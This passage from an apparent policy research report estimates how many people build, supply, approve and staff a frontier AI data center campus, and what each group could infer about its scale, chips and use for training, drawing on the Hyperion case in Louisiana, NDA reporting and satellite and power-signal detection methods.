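The estimate below assumes that people make every physical repair, because none of the companies quoted above attributes its staffing figures to repair robots. If robots could reliably swap servers and cables, they would mainly replace hardware technicians, and the site would still need facility technicians and guards.

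### Staff for the reference campus

The table assumes seven buildings, each with three facility technicians on duty at all times, and 50 more across the campus who work only days. It also assumes 19 guards on duty at any time (two per building and five for gates and patrols) and four controls operators. The number of hardware technicians comes from the repair rates. The other staffing numbers are judgments about how an owner would staff such a site.

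| Group | Best guess | Range | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility technicians | 150 | 70–250 | Building owner or maintenance contractor |
| Hardware technicians | 60 | 10–200 | Owner of the computers or its contractor |
| Network and cabling staff | 30 | 10–60 | Owner of the computers or its contractor |
| Controls operators | 20 | 10–30 | Building owner or maintenance contractor |
| Guards | 90 | 50–150 | Security contractor |
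| Managers, safety, stores and cleaning | 100 | 40–160 | Mixed |
| Vendor field engineers, full-time equivalent | 25 | 10–60 | Equipment makers |
| All on-site staff | 475 | 300–900 | |

The total is between two simpler estimates. Abilene's forecast of 400 jobs, scaled by power, gives about 330 for the reference campus. JLARC's ratio of 50 workers per 250,000 square feet, applied to Abilene's 4 million square feet and scaled the same way, gives about 670. The low end of the total is higher than the sum of the groups' lowest values because a campus is unlikely to be at the minimum in every group at once. A gas plant on the site might add 30 to 60 people, though this is also a guess.

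Turnover adds to the number of people who have worked at the site. In Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), about three-quarters of companies that run data centers for their own use said departing employees had typically stayed more than three years, compared with about half of colocation companies, which rent space to others. The report doesn't give an annual turnover rate, but taking the middle of each answer range gives average stays of roughly 5 and 3.5 years, or annual turnover of 20% and 29%. This estimate is crude, and stays look shorter than they will eventually be because an expanding industry has many recent hires. Junior and mid-level operations staff leave most often, according to 57% of the owners and operators surveyed.

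At those rates, a campus with 475 workers would replace about 95 to 140 of them a year, and between 950 and 1,150 different people would work there over five years. Guards may leave faster than the technicians Uptime asked about, which would raise the total. Visiting vendor engineers could add several hundred more over the same period, even if many came back each year.

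## Utility, supplier and government staff who handle the project

Site headcounts leave out people who help build or run a campus but may never visit it, such as the grid engineers who study its power request, the bankers who finance it and the factory workers who build its transformers. Their employers rarely publish how many people worked on a particular project. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a good place to start counting, because the local utility, Entergy, needed a public regulator's approval to supply it.

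### A power request in Louisiana

Entergy knew about Hyperion before most of the state government did. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with 12 participants. In January 2024, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive and an economic development executive hosted half a dozen people from Meta, who were looking for a site in the South. Days later, the development executive alerted the acting head of the state's business agency. Entergy, Meta and the agency met with the governor in early February and began discussing specifics by video in March. They were soon meeting three times a week.

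A customer that wants this much power applies to the utility, whose planning engineers study what the new load would do to the grid. A steady-state study checks whether any line or transformer would overload. A short-circuit study calculates how much current would flow in a fault, so engineers can choose breakers that can interrupt it. Two kinds of simulation then test whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, and one of them is detailed enough to capture the fast electronics in a data center's power supplies. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026), in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, consider all four necessary for today's largest customers.

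They also find no agreement on whether the utility or the regional grid operator should run the studies. If a campus has its own generators, the grid operator may study it separately under its rules for power plants, so two teams can have the project's details. The studies might involve 10 to 40 engineers and consultants, though this is a guess.

Those engineers also work on other sites, so adding up the engineers for every campus would count many of them several times. Texas's grid operator designed its process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports 80 requests there for more than 1 GW each.

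On October 30, 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants and the transmission equipment to serve a single customer. The case took almost ten months. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) names most of the people in the table, and Muller's *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected* (2026) names the five commissioners.

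| People named in the case | Number |
|---|---|
| Entergy's witnesses | 11 |
| Entergy's lawyers | 8 |
| Witnesses and lawyers for the commission's staff | 7 |
| Witnesses for other parties | 8 |
| Representatives of other parties to the settlement | 3 |
| Commissioners | 5 |
| Total | 42 |

The true number is higher. Seven more organizations intervened in the case without joining the settlement, and they presumably had lawyers too. People also had to research answers to the more than 1,400 written requests for information that the commission's staff and the intervenors submitted. If each of Entergy's 11 witnesses relied on five to ten colleagues, the total would be roughly 100 to 150 people.

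*Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel* names Meta's subsidiary Laidley as the customer, but the public version blacks out the number of megawatts. Kunkel testified for groups that opposed Entergy's application, so even the project's opponents could learn its exact load if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

Meta was not a party to the case. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* describes how opponents tried to bring the company into the case because they could not otherwise get the evidence they wanted. Muller reports that in August 2026 Meta was still asking the commission to keep its project records from the public.

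Work on lines and substations follows the approval. The settlement lists eight new substations that Meta pays for, and bigger equipment at an existing one. One of the eight will lower the voltage from 500,000 to 230,000 volts. This work needs designers, surveyors, agents who negotiate rights of way, buyers, and crews to build the lines and substations. The settlement gives no crew sizes, but if 20 to 40 people build each substation and no crew moves on to the next, the eight would take 160 to 320 people. The reference campus has about half Hyperion's original load, so it might need half as many people.

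### Gas plants and their suppliers

Entergy is building two of the three plants in Richland Parish, near the campus, and the third at Killona, in the south of the state. The settlement treats all three as serving the utility's customers in general, so a pipefitter at Killona has little reason to connect the job with Meta.

*Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground in Richland Parish for Two Gas-Fired Power Plants* (Cook, 2025) reports more than 5,000 construction jobs and 500 permanent ones. Those figures match the forecasts for the data center, so they probably don't describe the power plants. At EPA's rate for combined-cycle gas plants, the 1,500 MW in Richland Parish would take about 7,000 person-years of work, including some in factories and offices.

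Fortune (2026) reports an agreement for seven more plants for Meta's enlarged campus, which would bring the total to 7.5 gigawatts. The commission was due to vote on the expansion in December 2026 (Alford and Jacobs, 2026, *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*). Many of the same lawyers and engineers probably worked on both requests.

A developer that generates its own power can deal with fewer of the utility's staff, but it must also work with a turbine supplier, a gas pipeline company and officials who issue air permits. The supplier may learn of the project first. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reports that Solaris, a company that rents out generating equipment, agreed to provide 500 MW for ten years to an unknown firm called Hatchbo. Solaris disclosed the deal to investors without naming the technology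 company behind Hatchbo. When Hunterbrook asked environmental officials in Arkansas, where Hatchbo had registered, they had received no permit application from the firm for a data center.

Developers sometimes start running equipment before they have the permit for it. According to Hunterbrook Media, 20 gas turbines were running at xAI's Colossus 2 before the company received the air permit it needed. However, a developer cannot run turbines without a supplier and a source of gas.

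An air permit usually involves the developer's consultants, an engineer at the state agency, a specialist who models how the exhaust spreads, and their supervisors. Including staff at the turbine and pipeline companies, 30 to 100 people might handle the gas supply and permits for the reference campus before any builders arrive, though this is another guess.

### Equipment makers, drivers and lenders

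Makers of transformers, switchgear, chillers, racks and chips don't usually publish how many of their employees work on one campus, so for most of them this report can only list the roles involved. A supplier's account manager and project engineers handle the whole order, so they know how many units the customer wants and where and when they will be delivered. A worker who winds a transformer coil handles one unit, and a worker in a chip plant may not know which customer will get the chip. If 15 to 25 firms supply the main equipment for the reference campus and each assigns five to ten people to the order, 75 to 250 people each know their own firm's full order.

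Freight is a little easier to estimate. The 13,000 tons of steel at Fairwater would fill about 650 trucks at 20 tons each. The reference campus's 5,000 GPU racks would need another 500 loads at ten racks per truck. Concrete, pipe, cable and generators would add more loads, but a driver can make dozens of trips, so a few hundred drivers seems reasonable. Each driver knows the address and what is on the truck, while a dispatcher sees all the deliveries. The largest transformers need state permits for oversized loads, so highway officials learn about them.

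Lenders and insurers have to understand the whole project, because they cannot price the risk without knowing what it costs, how much power it will have and who will pay the rent. A project this expensive may involve 50 to 200 of these people, including bankers, fund managers, lawyers, underwriters and engineers who check the plans for the lenders.

Hyperion's financiers may have known more about the project's financing than its regulator did. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* cites reporting that a joint venture created by the investment firm Blue Owl now owns 80% of the data center and Meta owns 20%. According to Earthjustice, Meta incorporated a new parent company on the day the commission approved the gas plants and had not disclosed the plan during the case. Earthjustice represents opponents of the project, so this is one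 side's account.

### What land sellers and officials find out

Developers try to tell land sellers as little as possible. A Visa executive said at a conference run by the trade publication Bisnow that the price rises "exponentially" once a seller knows who is buying. Officials need to know more because they have to approve zoning, tax breaks and roads. Developers ask both sellers and officials to sign NDAs.

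*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News investigation, reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide the real developer. Five elected officials said their NDAs barred them from sharing information with constituents.

The most detailed case is Mason County, Kentucky, where an unnamed company sought thousands of acres from 20 residents. Three men offered $10 million to one of them, Timothy Grosser, for his 250-acre farm. Their spokesman would not identify the company, the kind of development or himself. If Grosser signed an NDA, he would get limited information about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the company's name. He refused, but 18 of the 20 residents agreed to sell. One family that had signed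 learned from neighbors that the land was for a data center and asked to get out of the contract.

Five months after Grosser's refusal, officials said at a public meeting that the county was a possible data center site. They rejected records requests from a resident and from NBC. But records from the regional power cooperative revealed the project's size by showing that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a load of 2.2 gigawatts.

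Other projects came to light in different ways:

| Project | What the public did not know | How it came out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason County, Kentucky | That it was a data center, and its size | Public meeting, then power cooperative's records | Kainz |
| Project Blue, Pima County, Arizona | That Amazon was behind it | Leak to a local news outlet; NBC later obtained a county memo | Kainz |
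| Project Klondike, Piqua, Ohio | That Meta appears to be behind it | Address in a shell company's corporate filing | Hunterbrook Media |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | That a data center was coming | Entergy's application to the regulator | Riegel |

Companies sometimes kept their involvement in a project secret. The mayor of Saint Charles, Missouri, signed an NDA about a 440-acre project and pleaded for months for permission to say more. The developers withdrew the project after protests, and the large technology company behind it remained unidentified.

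Officials can also approve a project without knowing much about it. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city council voted 12–0 for an agreement with a shell company, and neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data center. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* found that 14 months passed between the first NDA and the announcement of a possible data center. Clerks who process zoning papers may not learn much from them either. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* describes a nine-building campus in Georgia that began as a request to rezone rural land for "light industrial" use.

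In Louisiana, the group of officials involved in Meta's project grew within months. When Meta's representatives first met with the governor, in February 2024, he knew which company they worked for, but they did not tell the speaker of the state House or the head of the business agency. Weeks later, the governor had all the cabinet secretaries and several legislators sign NDAs at a meeting. One legislator let colleagues rewrite his bill into a tax break for data centers before he knew why. The parish assessor signed a confidentiality agreement that summer. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reports that US Representative Julia Letlow signed an NDA with Laidley in June.

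Published accounts and Entergy's application identify 22 people outside Meta, almost all by name, who worked on Hyperion or knew something about it before the application became public. The total was probably over 100, counting the rest of the cabinet, the landowners and the staff who helped Entergy's witnesses. The project still stayed out of public view for about nine months, though Riegel notes that local officials were already hearing about it.

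WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) reports that the governor's nondisclosure agreement requires its own existence to be kept confidential and lasts for five years after the relationship ends. It allows disclosures required by law, but only if the state tries to limit them. Reporters obtained the agreement through a public records request.

Statewide counts of NDAs are a poor guide to how many people work on any one project. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) found at least 50 public officials who had signed NDAs with the state's business agency, but some of those NDAs covered a steel mill or a golf tournament. In the same article, the agency's head confirms that Meta made everyone in the Hyperion negotiations sign a separate agreement, but nobody has published a list of those agreements. Type Investigations' *Gag order* (2026) reports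 that more than 100 people in the governor's office have also signed confidentiality agreements, but as a general condition of their jobs.

One person can also belong to several groups. Hazelwood (2026) found in *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* that a state senator helped bring in Hyperion and later, with business partners, sold hundreds of acres to Entergy for a power plant. The senator denies wrongdoing.

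NBC's investigation is good evidence that a developer who wants secrecy still has to tell dozens of outsiders something about the project. It is weaker evidence that secrets get out, because reporters cannot review a proposal that nobody has discovered. Most of these companies also wanted to hide their plans only until they had land and approvals, and NDAs are not always necessary even for that. *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a $10 billion data center is under construction in another Louisiana parish without NDAs.

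### A rough total for the reference campus

| Group | Number of people | Basis | What they handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, grid operator, regulator and other parties to the case | 100–200 | 42 named in Louisiana, plus an allowance for staff and study teams | The whole site's power supply |
| State and local officials | 30–100 | Partly documented in Louisiana | The whole site, sometimes without the company's name |
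| Lenders, insurers and their advisers | 50–200 | Guess from a list of roles | The whole project |
| Suppliers' sales and engineering staff | 75–250 | Guess | One supplier's whole order |
| Turbine, pipeline and air-permit staff, if the site makes its own power | 30–100 | Guess | The on-site power plant |
| Land sellers | 1–40 | 20 approached in Mason County | Their own land |
| Line and substation crews | 80–160 | Guess, from the number of substations at Hyperion | One substation or stretch of line |
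| Workers who build electrical and cooling modules | 450–900 | Estimated above from one electrical shop | Single units |
| Other factory workers | No estimate | Roles only | Single units or parts |
| Truck drivers | A few hundred | Guess from the number of loads | One load at a time |

The first three rows total 180 to 500 people who deal with the project as a whole. That is far fewer than the 12,000 who might work on the site during construction, but most of those workers see only their own part of the project.

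### China and the Gulf

Nearly all of these records are American. They exist because US utilities have to justify new power plants in public, companies have to disclose information to investors, and reporters can request government documents. There may be no comparable records for a campus in China or the Gulf, so a similar count would be much harder there.

The approval process also differs there. In China, government planners review the energy use of large projects, and state-owned companies run almost the entire grid. Government-controlled companies also dominate the power supply in Abu Dhabi. A state that owns the utility and the land does not need a contested hearing or private land sellers. Of the 42 people named in the Louisiana case, perhaps only Entergy's 11 witnesses would still have been needed. The project would still need engineers to study the load, crews to build the substations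 and factories to make the transformers, so the number of people off site would probably fall by a few hundred at most.

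## What each group could infer about scale and purpose

About 14,500 people would have helped build, supply, approve or run the reference campus by the end of its first year of operation, based on the midpoint of each range estimated so far. To know what the campus is for, one of them would have to work out five things: that something large is being built, that it is a data center, roughly how much power it will draw, that it holds AI chips, and that it trains frontier models for a particular company.

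People can learn about a data center's scale and purpose in different orders. A technician who unpacks GPUs knows that the site holds AI chips but may not know how much power it draws, while a substation worker may know the power draw but not what the power is for. A banker can know who rents the site without knowing whether the chips are used for training.

### What people see at work

| Group | People | What they handle | What they could work out from it |
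|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and land sellers | 320 | Single loads, or their own land | Something large is coming |
| Factory workers who build modules | 700 | Single electrical or cooling units | Perhaps that the customer is a data center |
| Line and substation crews | 120 | The grid connection | The site's power, but not necessarily its use |
| Earthwork, shell and other crews | 4,600 | Foundations, steel, walls, roofs | Probably that it is a data center |
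| Electrical and cooling crews | 6,300 | Switchgear, busways, chillers, coolant pipes | A data center, probably for AI; its power, with some arithmetic |
| Rack and network crews | 900 | Racks and fiber | AI chips, and a network that could support training |
| Commissioning teams | 200 | Every system in a building, under load | The power of each building; AI, from the heat per rack |
| Facility technicians and controls operators | 200 | Power and cooling equipment in use | The power of the site; probably AI |
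| Hardware and network staff | 100 | Chips, switches and their faults | AI chips; possibly training and the user |
| Guards, managers and other site staff | 250 | Gates, stores, offices | A data center, probably for AI |
| Vendor field engineers | 200 | Their own company's machines | A data center; sometimes its power |
| Utility and regulatory staff, officials, lenders | 340 | The whole project, on paper | A data center and its power; often the company |
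| Suppliers' sales and engineering staff | 160 | One supplier's whole order | A data center; often its power |
| Design-office staff | 100 | The drawings | Everything except what the chips will run |

The builder figures split the earlier estimate of 12,000 by each trade's share of the work. The design-office figure is based on the office staff who worked on Abilene. The table leaves out workers who make chips, transformers and other parts, because no one has counted them. It also leaves out the engineers and researchers who run the computing jobs remotely. They know exactly what the site is for but may live anywhere.

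A tradesperson may need only one number to estimate the power of a whole campus. An electrician who knows that each hall at Abilene can supply 25 MW to computing equipment can count four halls per building and eight buildings, then multiply to get 800 MW. Epoch AI puts Abilene's IT power at 824 MW. The substation crews could estimate the campus's power without seeing the halls, since the two substations have a combined capacity of 1,200 MW, the same as the planned facility power.

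Electricity bills are a less direct guide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) scales up measurements from individual servers to simulate a whole facility. The simulated facility drew 73% to 80% of the power it was designed for, even with every server in use. A utility employee who saw only the bills would therefore underestimate the site's capacity by a fifth or more.

### From power to chips

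How much computing capacity a given amount of power supports depends on the chips. An old rule of thumb is that 10 MW supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,000 per MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the smallest data center that inspectors would detect. For Shackelford, Epoch AI projects 3.62 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 MW of IT power, or about 2,600 per MW. The old rule would underestimate that site's capacity by a factor of 2.6.

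| Chips | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Reference campus (710–830 MW of IT power) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, by the old rule | 1,000 | 0.7–0.8 million |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 1,240 | 0.9–1.0 million |
| Rubin, as expected at Shackelford | 2,590 | 1.8–2.1 million |

The old rule overestimates how many chips a megawatt can support, even for the H100. That chip is rated at 700 watts, and when Epoch AI has no better figure, it multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and its supporting equipment. At that ratio, a megawatt of IT power supports about 820 H100s.

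Confusing facility power with IT power adds another error, although the two errors can cancel. Suppose someone applies the old rule to the reference campus's 1,000 MW of facility power and gets a million H100-equivalents. If the campus has Blackwell chips, that estimate is about right, because overestimating the IT power offsets underestimating the H100-equivalents per megawatt. If it has Rubin chips, the estimate is half the true figure.

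Buildings on the same campus can also differ in computing power per megawatt. Each of Shackelford's ten buildings will have 140 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI expects about 2,200 H100-equivalents per MW in the first five and almost 3,000 in the others, which open later. An electrician could wire the first and sixth buildings without noticing this difference.

An error of this size can change the conclusion. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Shackelford's 1,400 MW would be too little for such a run by the old rule, but more than enough with Rubin chips.

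The opening date and the owner's name narrow the range considerably. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are in a building, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. That means two recent generations of Google's own chips for a Google site that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025. Construction workers know when a building is due to open, so some of them could make the same guess. The guess would be less reliable in a country that cannot buy the newest chips and fills new buildings with old ones.

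Epoch AI's two estimates of Shackelford's computing capacity differ by 16%. *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* gives 4.2 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power. The power figures are probably consistent, because 1,400 MW of IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual 1.4 is 1,960 MW of facility power.

### Signs of AI

Power per rack is the easiest sign for an electrician to notice. Racks in traditional data centers use about 7 to 10 kW and AI racks can use 30 to 100 kW, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Nvidia's newest racks use more than 100 kW. Anyone who installs the plug-in boxes above the racks can read the power ratings on the boxes. Pipefitters get a similar clue when they run coolant lines to every row.

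Neither sign is proof, because scientific supercomputers also have dense, liquid-cooled racks, but hardly any of them use close to hundreds of megawatts. Bitcoin mines can be very large (Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government list of 137 mining sites, some as big as 500 MW), but mining machines need very little networking, so a mine doesn't need thousands of miles of fiber. By 2026, someone who knows that a site is a data center and roughly how big it is can be fairly confident that it is for AI.

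Rack crews and hardware technicians can identify the chips from part numbers on the equipment, on its packaging and in the repair software. They can then look up the chip model to find the figure needed to convert power to computing capacity. If one of them also knew the number of racks, they could estimate that capacity better than Epoch AI can from satellite images.

### Signs of training

It is much harder to tell whether the chips train models or serve users, because the hardware is largely the same and an owner can switch a site from one use to the other without electrical work.

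A network that connects every hall at high speed suggests that the owner wanted the option of training across the whole site. In large training runs, each GPU calculates its share of the update to the model, and then all the GPUs exchange results before the next step. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power use of these runs, describes tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs working in lockstep. A network engineer would recognize this network design, but a technician who pulls cable through one hall probably would not.

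Connections inside a server are less useful for inferring purpose. Heavy traffic there may not distinguish training from serving users, because both benefit from splitting work among neighboring chips, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

The other clue is how power use changes over time. Measured by the hour, training resembles a steady industrial load that can last for months, whereas serving users follows their daily and weekly habits, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). An ordinary utility meter can record this difference. But *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found that the daily pattern became weaker at high utilization, because the servers were already close to fully occupied. An owner with billions of dollars of chips will try to keep them busy at night too, so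 a steady load is weak evidence of training. Koopmanschap and Barten list other electricity users with steady loads, including Bitcoin mines and factories that run around the clock.

During training, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the whole facility could detect this cycle. They simulated a data center in which 90% of the peak computing load was either one large training run or a service for users, with smaller jobs in the background. Their algorithm tracks the cycle as its speed changes. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs by operators who made no attempt to hide them, and it raised a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.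 Ordinary billing meters record far less often, so most utility staff don't have the data.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated power data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. The algorithm also detects training only indirectly, by finding a regular cycle in power use. Kimpson and colleagues note that faulty control equipment can produce a similar cycle, as can a large batch of user requests that the chips process in identical steps.

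Some utilities have fast sensors. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion used them to record data center loads for a year and found that the loads rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers had first mistaken this cycle for a grid stability problem. Even with the right measurements and training, they needed a long record to recognize that computers were causing it. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes in such loads automatically and tests it on Dominion's data, which may help engineers recognize the pattern sooner.

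Grid rules may make the signal fainter. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, another US utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, a range that includes the swings caused by training. In the model Kimpson and colleagues use, power drops by about 30% during each exchange of results. *EasyRider* gives drops of 80% to 95% for some clusters. Even at 30%, a single job on all the reference campus's chips would make its power draw swing by more than 200 MW, so an owner under Southern's rule would have to smooth out nearly all of the swing.

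None of these signs shows that the model in training is a frontier model. Training has also become harder to recognize, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of attempts at a task, and the chips then do much the same work as when they serve users. An engineer who saw one job occupy the entire campus for weeks could reasonably guess that it was training a frontier model. A grid engineer with a fast meter could make a weaker guess, and few other people outside the AI company have any basis for guessing.

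### What outsiders have worked out

Researchers with no access to these sites can still estimate their scale from partial information. Epoch AI's method starts with cooling equipment, because chillers and cooling towers usually stand outdoors and almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Its researchers count the cooling units in a satellite image and measure each unit's fans and floor space. They estimate the cooling capacity per unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. To estimate the IT power, they multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from computers.

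At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow through the towers, as given in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same number. Where Epoch AI could compare the method with another estimate, its result was 77% to 118% of that estimate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two.

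The method also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they realized was impossible for a building of that size. A pipefitter who had worked there would not have made this mistake. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

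Epoch AI also compares its estimates with the generator capacity listed in air-quality permits. This check is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than peak load. For Abilene, Epoch AI's six sources gave a range of 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

Sometimes a building's appearance is enough to identify its owner. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. An electrician who has worked for several of these companies might recognize a design just as easily.

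This work has limits even for people who do it full time. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Some of the remaining capacity is in smaller sites, which Epoch AI gives lower priority. Its researchers also acknowledge that even a perfect analysis of a site would sometimes not show who uses it.

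One case study in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. A viewer could infer that something was about to be built, but nothing in the image identifies it as a data center. The developer announced the project that October. In April 2025 it said that the steel structure was finished, but images from that month show that parts of the foundations were still missing.

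The other case study covers xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The local utility gave the planned capacity of one substation there as 150 MW. Another looked about the same size in the images, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which the utility later confirmed. Estimates based on the cooling equipment gave a much wider range, 200 to 500 MW, for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The analyst concluded that satellite images work well for tracking construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown data centers, and that they cannot show the chips.

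Hunterbrook Media linked a proposed data center in Piqua, Ohio, to Meta without studying the site. City officials had signed an NDA that barred them from naming the owner of J5, the firm behind the project. J5's annual filing in Nevada listed its address as a building in Meta's headquarters complex, and its manager had been a senior lawyer at Facebook. Hunterbrook also examined 78 companies that listed the same incorporation specialist as an officer. Six had links to data centers, and four of those were confirmed Meta subsidiaries. This is strong evidence about who is behind the project, but it gives no information about the site's power or chips.

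The same method can also be inconclusive. The specialist's name appears in the filings of Hatchbo, the firm that arranged to rent 500 MW of generating equipment, but Hunterbrook found no confirmation that Meta is involved.

### What workers notice, and what they say

People don't always draw the conclusions their work allows. The truck driver who was injured at Abilene's second Stargate site told Chow that he doesn't think much about what the data centers are for. To him they were one more project in a long career. He knew the address and what was in his load, and he returned several times, so he could have noticed a good deal about the site's progress.

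Workers can also get basic facts wrong. Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter site work continues despite high court's pause on permits* quotes a man on his first day at the New Mexico site who had heard it was "the biggest data center in Texas". A concrete worker who had been there since January said of his employer's role, "We're just the foundation", and complained that supervisors told the crews very little. He still knew the data center was for AI, and objected to the water it would use.

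Many electricians think about the purpose of these sites. WIRED's *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* describes arguments on a popular electricians' forum about whether it is ethical to work on them. One electrician in the Midwest looked for data center work because he expected AI to be a major part of the future, and his employer promoted him to management within months. He probably learned much more about the site after the promotion.

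All these workers were on publicly known projects. They may have learned what they were building from the news rather than from their work, so their knowledge is poor evidence of what crews at an undeclared site would realize. A better test would be the people who worked at Abilene between June 2024, when construction began, and January 2025, when President Trump announced Stargate. More than 1,000 were on site by the end of that period, but nobody seems to have published what they thought they were building.

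Even companies working on a data center may not learn the client's name until the deal is signed or work has begun, according to LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm. The firm sells information about upcoming projects, so it has a reason to emphasize the secrecy. But its account fits the NDAs in Kentucky that withheld the company's name from landowners.

Some people will talk about a project despite a contract that forbids them to. Two electricians at Abilene spoke to Chow anonymously because they had signed NDAs. The electrician in WIRED's article asked for anonymity because his employer had not authorized him to speak. Two workers at Project Jupiter criticized the data center under their own names.

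The Abilene electricians described a lack of cold drinking water, missing soap and confiscated fans. One blamed "the whole AI race" for the pace of work, so he knew what the site was for, but neither is quoted on its power or its chips. The workers at Project Jupiter talked about pay and water. Reporters had asked about working conditions and local hiring, and an inspector would ask different questions. The interviews therefore don't establish whether these workers could have said anything about their site's size, or whether they would have been as willing to discuss it.

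NDAs can also draw attention to a project. NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that residents at a public meeting in Boyce, Louisiana, shouted "They signed an NDA!" after learning that they could not see an environmental study. An electrician who has to sign an NDA before laying conduit learns at least that the client wants secrecy.

An inspector might have trouble finding these people afterwards. In June 2026, Oracle had records of 2,105 construction workers at Project Jupiter but could not match about 1,600 of them to a ZIP code. Their employers presumably had better records, but those records are spread among many subcontractors.

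### How many people could know

The table below shows how many people could reach each conclusion from what they handle at work, assuming nobody has announced the project. It excludes anyone who learns about the project from a friend or colleague. Both columns use the same headcounts and differ only in their assumptions about who can draw each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Low | High | Who counts in the low case | Who else counts in the high case |
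|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something large is going up | 13,800 | 14,500 | Everyone except module factory workers | Module factory workers |
| It is a data center | 8,800 | 14,500 | Crews who fit out and test the halls; site staff; vendor engineers; people who deal with the whole project or a whole order | Earthwork and shell crews, line crews, drivers, land sellers, module factory workers |
| Its approximate power | 800 | 2,600 | Utility staff, officials, lenders, designers, commissioning teams, facility technicians and controls operators | Suppliers' staff, vendor engineers, substation crews, one in five electrical and cooling workers |
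| It holds AI chips | 1,400 | 8,800 | Rack and network crews, commissioning teams, hardware and network staff, designers, lenders | Electrical and cooling crews, other site staff, vendor engineers, suppliers' staff, utility staff, officials |
| Which company uses it | 70 | 540 | One in five utility staff, officials and lenders | The rest of those groups, designers, hardware and network staff |
| It trains frontier models | 0 | 140 | Nobody | Hardware and network staff, 40 utility engineers with fast meters |

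Probably close to 14,500 people could actually tell that the site is a data center. Once the equipment is in place, long, nearly windowless buildings with rows of generators and a large substation are hard to mistake for anything else. The main exceptions would be some factory workers and the people who leave before the equipment is installed, such as the earthwork crews.

The estimate for AI chips ranges from 1,400 to 8,800, depending mostly on whether electricians and pipefitters recognize dense racks and liquid cooling as signs of AI chips. Many of them do in 2026, so the figure seems likely to be in the upper half of the range. Five years earlier, it would probably have been near the bottom.

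The range for power is narrower, but the high figure is based on a guess that one in five people could calculate capacity from equipment ratings. That share is reasonable because supervisors made up about 15% of Rosendin's crew at Abilene in mid-2025 and would make up about 22% of Southland's, and most of them work from drawings that include those ratings. Fewer people would have any reason to do the calculation. The 800 people in the low case have jobs that require them to know the capacity of a building or the whole site.

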